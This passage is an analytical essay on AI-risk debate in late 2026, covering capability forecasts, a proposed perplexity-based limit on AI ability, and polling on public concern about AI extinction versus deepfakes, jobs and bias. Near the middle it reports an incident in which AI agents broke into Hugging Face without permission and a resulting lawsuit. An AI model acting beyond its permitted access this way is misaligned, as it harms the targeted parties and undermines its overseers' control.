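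Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) links such harm to hype. Exaggerated claims about AI have encouraged its use in war and health care before it is ready and made people more willing to accept its wrong answers. Warnings that AI may soon surpass everyone could have the same effect, though an officer who fears AI might also check its work more carefully.

*The Nation* called AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. It wanted governments to nationalise the companies and create an international system against proliferation, which are more drastic measures than anything Amodei proposed. The magazine treated present harm as a reason to take stronger action against future harm. It did not reject the extinction warnings outright, but it argued that speculation about rogue AI helps people avoid thinking about obedient AI.

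### November and December 2026

On 10 November the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward sharply in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Previously, even the most aggressive forecast had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

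These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and extinction would require several further steps. They rest mainly on an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company. If that estimate is wrong, the dates will move again, as they have before. Forecasters and safety researchers read each other's work and often know each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people working independently.

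On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had described it as a "warning shot". No court has ruled on the claim. California is treating a case of AI acting without permission as ordinary corporate negligence, which is close to what Seymour wanted because it blames human decisions. The suit also suggests that public warnings may weaken a company's legal defence, since a company that has often said its systems might escape control will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

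On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

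Pachocki suggested perplexity as the measure for such limits. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. If the model typically gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is eight. A better model gives the correct word a higher probability, so its perplexity is lower. The idea is to use one number that falls steadily as models improve, instead of tests that may soon become too easy for new models.

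Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he thought the measure missed much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also warned that the measure would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. This training can make a model much better at acting in the world without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay under the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

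Kaplan's objections seem right, but like Margaret Mitchell's complaint about the pause letter's threshold, they concern only one measure. The proposal's more useful feature is that its limit depends on what AI can do rather than on a date. People who expect superintelligence in 2027 and people who expect it in 2060 could agree to the same limit, though the second group would expect it to apply later.

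### What separates the risks without the dates

By the end of 2026, several predictions from opposite sides of the old division had almost the same deadline.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | May 2030 at the latest | None |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | In one of two endings, AI kills almost everyone | 2030 | None |
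| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone | End of the decade | None |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Over 10% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |

If mass unemployment and human extinction might both happen by 2030, their expected dates do not justify calling one "short-term" and the other "long-term". Critics changed their arguments, though they did not always say so. Olson repeated Andrew Ng's old comparison with overpopulation on Mars. Ng had used it to make fun of a distant problem, but Olson's real objection was that the event's "probability and path remain deeply uncertain".

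Certainty is a better reason than timing to treat the risks differently, but some familiar short-term risks are also uncertain. Researchers have measured bias in facial recognition, and agents broke into Hugging Face. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% estimate against past cases, or Amodei's forecast about jobs, which most people would still call a short-term worry.

Extinction differs from every other risk in its severity, as Price had argued, but severity is a poor guide to what anyone should do next. The 10% figure does not help a minister who accepts it decide whether to fund research, demand audits or ban certain training runs.

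A risk's cause is a better guide to its remedy. Lavender concerns what commanders may order, so the laws of war and limits on targeting are the obvious place to start. The Hugging Face break-in shows a need for better containment and for making companies pay when it fails. A race drives recursive self-improvement, and no single company can end that race by being careful. Better control of OpenAI's agents would not protect a family from an army that is using its software as intended, and a weapons treaty would not have stopped those agents.

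## What the public fears and what campaigners tell it

In July 2023, within two months of the extinction statement, YouGov put the statement's exact wording to 1,001 American voters in a poll commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that 72% of the same voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

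Yet by the autumn of 2026, only about half a percent of Americans in Gallup's polls named AI or technology as the country's most important problem. The two results are compatible because the 2023 question measured how concerned people are when asked about AI, while Gallup's measures salience, or whether the issue comes to mind without prompting.

The 2023 question also made it easy to agree, because voters could call any number of things a global priority and did not have to say what they would give up to reduce the risk. Agreement also varied by group. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, only about 40% agreed with the same statement.

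### Concern from 2023 to 2026

YouGov is one of the few pollsters to repeat the same questions about AI for years (Our World in Data, 2026). One of these questions is how concerned Americans are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth".

In April 2023, soon after the pause letter, 46% of 20,810 adults told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, though at least four other possible causes worried more people. YouGov (2023) found 43% among 1,989 adults that November. Concern was lowest at the end of 2024, at 36% of 1,110 adults in a survey that MarketingProfs reported. It then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% that June, according to YouGov (2025), and YouGov (2026) found 45% among 1,099 adults surveyed from 31 March to 2 April 2026.

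The 45% is not meaningfully different from the 46% of three years earlier, given a margin of error of about four points. The fall and recovery in between were probably real. But Americans were no more worried about extinction than in the month after GPT-4 came out, despite *AI 2027*, the campaign to ban superintelligence and three years of major improvements in AI.

The surveys of March 2025 and spring 2026 also covered short-term harms, so they allow a direct comparison. The table combines the 2026 results with those from YouGov (2025), which had 1,132 respondents.

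| Possible result of AI | Very concerned, 2025 | Very concerned, 2026 | Very or somewhat, 2025 | Very or somewhat, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 85% | 81% |
| Political propaganda | 52% | 56% | 77% | 74% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 48% | 45% | 77% | 76% |
| Worse mental health problems | 33% | 43% | 65% | 72% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 35% | 37% | 64% | 65% |
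| End of the human race | 14% | 18% | 37% | 45% |

Far more people worried about each short-term harm in the table than about extinction. Even in 2026, twice as many people were very concerned about bias, the lowest-ranked of the five harms, as about extinction.

Most of the changes are too small to mean much, particularly because each person in the 2026 survey rated only ten of the 15 short-term harms on YouGov's list. The ten-point rise in strong concern about mental health is harder to dismiss. It came in the year when parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide and two bereaved parents testified to the Senate. Overall concern about extinction also rose by eight points without a clear fall in concern about jobs or bias, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that headlines about extinction do not make people discount immediate harms.

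General unease about AI grew mostly between 2022 and 2023. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life rose from 38% to 52% in that period. It then barely moved, and was 52% again in June 2026. Strong worry may still have grown within that half of the population. In December 2025, 63% of 1,001 registered voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

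### The polls of September and October 2026

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Supporters of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris gave broadly similar answers about the risk but differed more on a pause in AI development, which 44% of the right and 58% of the left supported.

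Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of 1,202 adults polled from 24 to 27 September were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the two concerns in the same order among 2,051 adults surveyed from 16 to 18 September.

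This preference doesn't fit neatly into either the short-term or the long-term group, because someone who fears misuse might be thinking of a scam, an election deepfake or a biological weapon.

On 8 October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most of the public seems to want the government to do both, though politicians and campaigners have argued for years over which concern should come first.

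It is hard to tell how much the September warnings changed anyone's mind, because none of these polls repeated YouGov's question about extinction. Quinnipiac did repeat one general question, and 53% in September expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

### "Concerned", "likely" and "most important"

Depending on the question, a pollster could report that nearly three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival or that hardly anyone cares. One of the lowest figures comes from The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which reports a 29 May to 3 June poll of 3,008 registered voters.

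| What people had to judge | Poll | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Should reducing extinction risk be a global priority? | AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 70% agreed |
| How concerned are they that AI could threaten human survival? | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat |
| How big is the risk that AI destroys humanity? | *Politico*, September 2026 | 63% at least moderate |
| How concerned are they that AI will end the human race? | YouGov, spring 2026 | 45% very or somewhat |
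| Is AI likely to make humanity extinct? | The Argument, early summer 2026 | 27% likely |
| Is AI one of their top two issues? | The Argument, early summer 2026 | 6% |
| What is the country's most important problem? | Gallup | About 0.5% AI or technology |

Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could* threaten survival, while YouGov asked whether it *will* end the human race, a much stronger claim. YouGov also let people say they were not sure, and 18% did, whereas only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out YouGov's unsure respondents raises its figure from 45% to about 54%. The rest of the gap could come from Quinnipiac's softer wording, the September news or differences between the samples.

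The word "concerned" is ambiguous. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post on an effective altruism forum, objected that YouGov's question doesn't separate how likely people think extinction is from how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably answer "very concerned" because extinction would be so bad, or "not very concerned" because they think it's unlikely.

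Answers can also be inconsistent. In another survey, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than were concerned about AI alone, although AI is a technology. Even fewer people name AI when they have to choose between causes. Across several Western countries, 9–16% told YouGov that AI was among the top three causes of human extinction, compared with 53–65% for nuclear war.

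The same problem affects polls about jobs. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026). Yet strong concern about job losses stayed roughly level in YouGov's surveys over almost the same period. People may expect others to lose their jobs but not expect to lose their own. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 64% expected fewer jobs nationally, but only 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI.

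Question wording seems to affect how far public opinion leans negative more than whether it does. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, 42% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% expected a positive one. In YouGov's spring survey, 46% expected negative effects on society and 31% expected positive ones.

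### Why so few people rank AI highly

The Argument's poll is particularly useful because it measured whether people believed AI would likely cause extinction and how highly the same people prioritized AI as an issue. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, made up of 25% who left AI out of their top two issues and about 2% who included it.

Roughly 7% of voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity therefore put it among their top two political issues, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. These estimates are crude because the published figures are rounded, but the belief seems to have made very little difference to whether voters treated AI as a leading issue.

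Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, thought the danger would stay theoretical until people saw AI affect their own lives. Some people may feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He also mentioned *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Others may call extinction "likely" without meaning it literally.

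The half a percent who named AI in Gallup's poll is low even for an open question, where answers scatter widely. In January 2026, 32% of Americans named the government or politicians as the top problem, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). By August, less than 1% named terrorism, which puts AI in the same range as a threat that people had largely stopped thinking about.

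The half-percent figure was already circulating within weeks of Coxon's resignation, so it probably reflects opinion from before the resignation. The closest later survey is Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), which polled 5,062 adults from 28 September to 4 October. Half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, about the same as the share very concerned about people being unable to find work (48%) but well below the shares for petrol and energy prices (74%), food prices (73%), healthcare costs (69%) and housing costs (66%).

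Pew's respondents could say they were very concerned about everything on the list, so this is only a rough measure of which issues matter most to them. Also, because the question was about the economy, someone worried only about extinction might have answered "not very concerned". Still, a month before the midterm elections, after three weeks of headlines about human extinction, respondents were no more concerned about AI than about groceries.

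### Other countries

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than much of the world. A 2026 survey of 32 countries by the polling company Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, most Americans called AI's current effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and 10% positive.

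Western countries also differ over short-term harms. When YouGov asked about AI's effect on job security, negative answers in Britain outnumbered positive ones by 56 percentage points, while Italians and Spaniards were slightly positive on balance. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in Britain were worried about AI's economic effects in May 2026. Nearly six in ten agreed with Dario Amodei's prediction about entry-level office jobs.

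*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between hypothetical AI rules presented in pairs. Each rule put either safety or innovation first, and the rules also varied in who would make them and at what level. Respondents chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first. This preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and not statistically significant in China.

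This is better evidence than a question about how concerned people are, because respondents had to give up one goal for another. But "safety" here covered AI at work, in policing and in war, so people who chose it could have wanted protection from biased cameras as easily as from a rogue superintelligence.

### The advice to talk about jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommended that campaigners talk about something else, rather than repeat the warning, if people fear extinction but do not act on that fear. They are advocates who want public pressure for AI regulation, and they work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They say they were themselves moved to act by early warnings of extinction, the message they now advise against.

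They gave three psychological reasons why most people respond differently:

- People avoid reminders of death, and defend their existing beliefs when they get one.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

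They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI. Their more concrete evidence came from Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the famous open letters, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when news spread of Adam Raine's suicide and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI.

They then tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, which is enough for a reliable ranking.

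The themes did not do equally well:

- **Jobs** scored highest.
- **Children** also did very well, and its three messages varied least in their scores.
- **Weapons of mass destruction** had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest people.
- **Mental health** lost ground because of one message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, people picked the theme as most and least compelling about equally often.
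- **Inequality** was more often among the least persuasive, though people aged 25 to 34 responded to it strongly.
- **Existential risk** scored lowest.

According to the paper's summary, existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The scores are also relative, so some theme had to come last even if all 18 messages would have moved people to act. Participants only judged the messages, so the test did not measure whether they would sign a petition or contact a representative. With three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health. A better message about extinction might have scored higher.

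The results don't fit the first psychological explanation well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and participants in the campaigners' focus groups repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had died by suicide as examples of the worst outcomes. If people simply avoided the subject of death, those themes should have done poorly too. Personal connection better explains why messages about jobs and children succeeded.

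People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs, the top-scoring theme, but they rarely connected the risk to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message can therefore be compelling without creating any demand for regulation. Children are the more promising theme, because parents are less likely to think they should deal with a dangerous chatbot by learning new skills.

Trippenbach and colleagues hoped that pressure over everyday harms would produce rules such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compared this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. But they admitted that a campaign could get no further than something like age limits for chatbots.

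The campaigners' plan reverses the distraction hypothesis by using attention to short-term harms to build support for reducing long-term risks. Brauner and Chan argued in 2023 that some measures help with both. But people who care about bereaved families for their own sake could reasonably object if campaigners treat those families mainly as a way to win support for something else.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

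Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard in March 2026 tested the opposite approach, in which a speaker argues directly and at length that AI could cause human extinction. Of the 89 people they could match, 35 changed their estimate of the risk, and 29 of those raised it. The share who strongly agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Ten people are too few to support any conclusion about experts, but the result is a reminder that argument can lower estimates as well as raise them.

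The audience had chosen to attend, and 93% already agreed about the global priority. The matched answers cover only half of the about 180 people who came. Respondents answered again right after the event, when some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the survey could not measure whether the change lasted. The question also included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised estimates.

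These results are compatible with the message test, because an hour of discussion may persuade people curious enough to come, while a single sentence about extinction leaves most others unmoved. Campaigners who want committed volunteers may need a different message from those who want millions of voters to care.

### Whether September 2026 counts against the advice

Ten months after the paper came out, a warning about extinction got more attention than any of the campaigns the paper had called ineffective. Within a week of Coxon's post, 48% of respondents to a *Politico* poll favoured a pause and 31% did not. The claim that most people will actively dismiss such a message now looks too strong.

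But besides delivering a message, Coxon had given up his job and shares to accuse his own industry. In Quinnipiac's poll later that month, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A story about an employee who quits in protest is easier to relate to than a probability of extinction, so the public response partly supports the advice to be concrete.

The advice was also about turning worry into political pressure, and there is much less evidence from September on this. A poll that finds support for a pause does not measure whether anyone would choose a candidate because of that issue. Pew's October survey still put household costs well ahead of AI, and The Argument had found in the summer that people who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to make AI a top issue. Repeating that poll and the test of 18 messages would show whether the resignation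 changed what voters act on or only what they had heard about.
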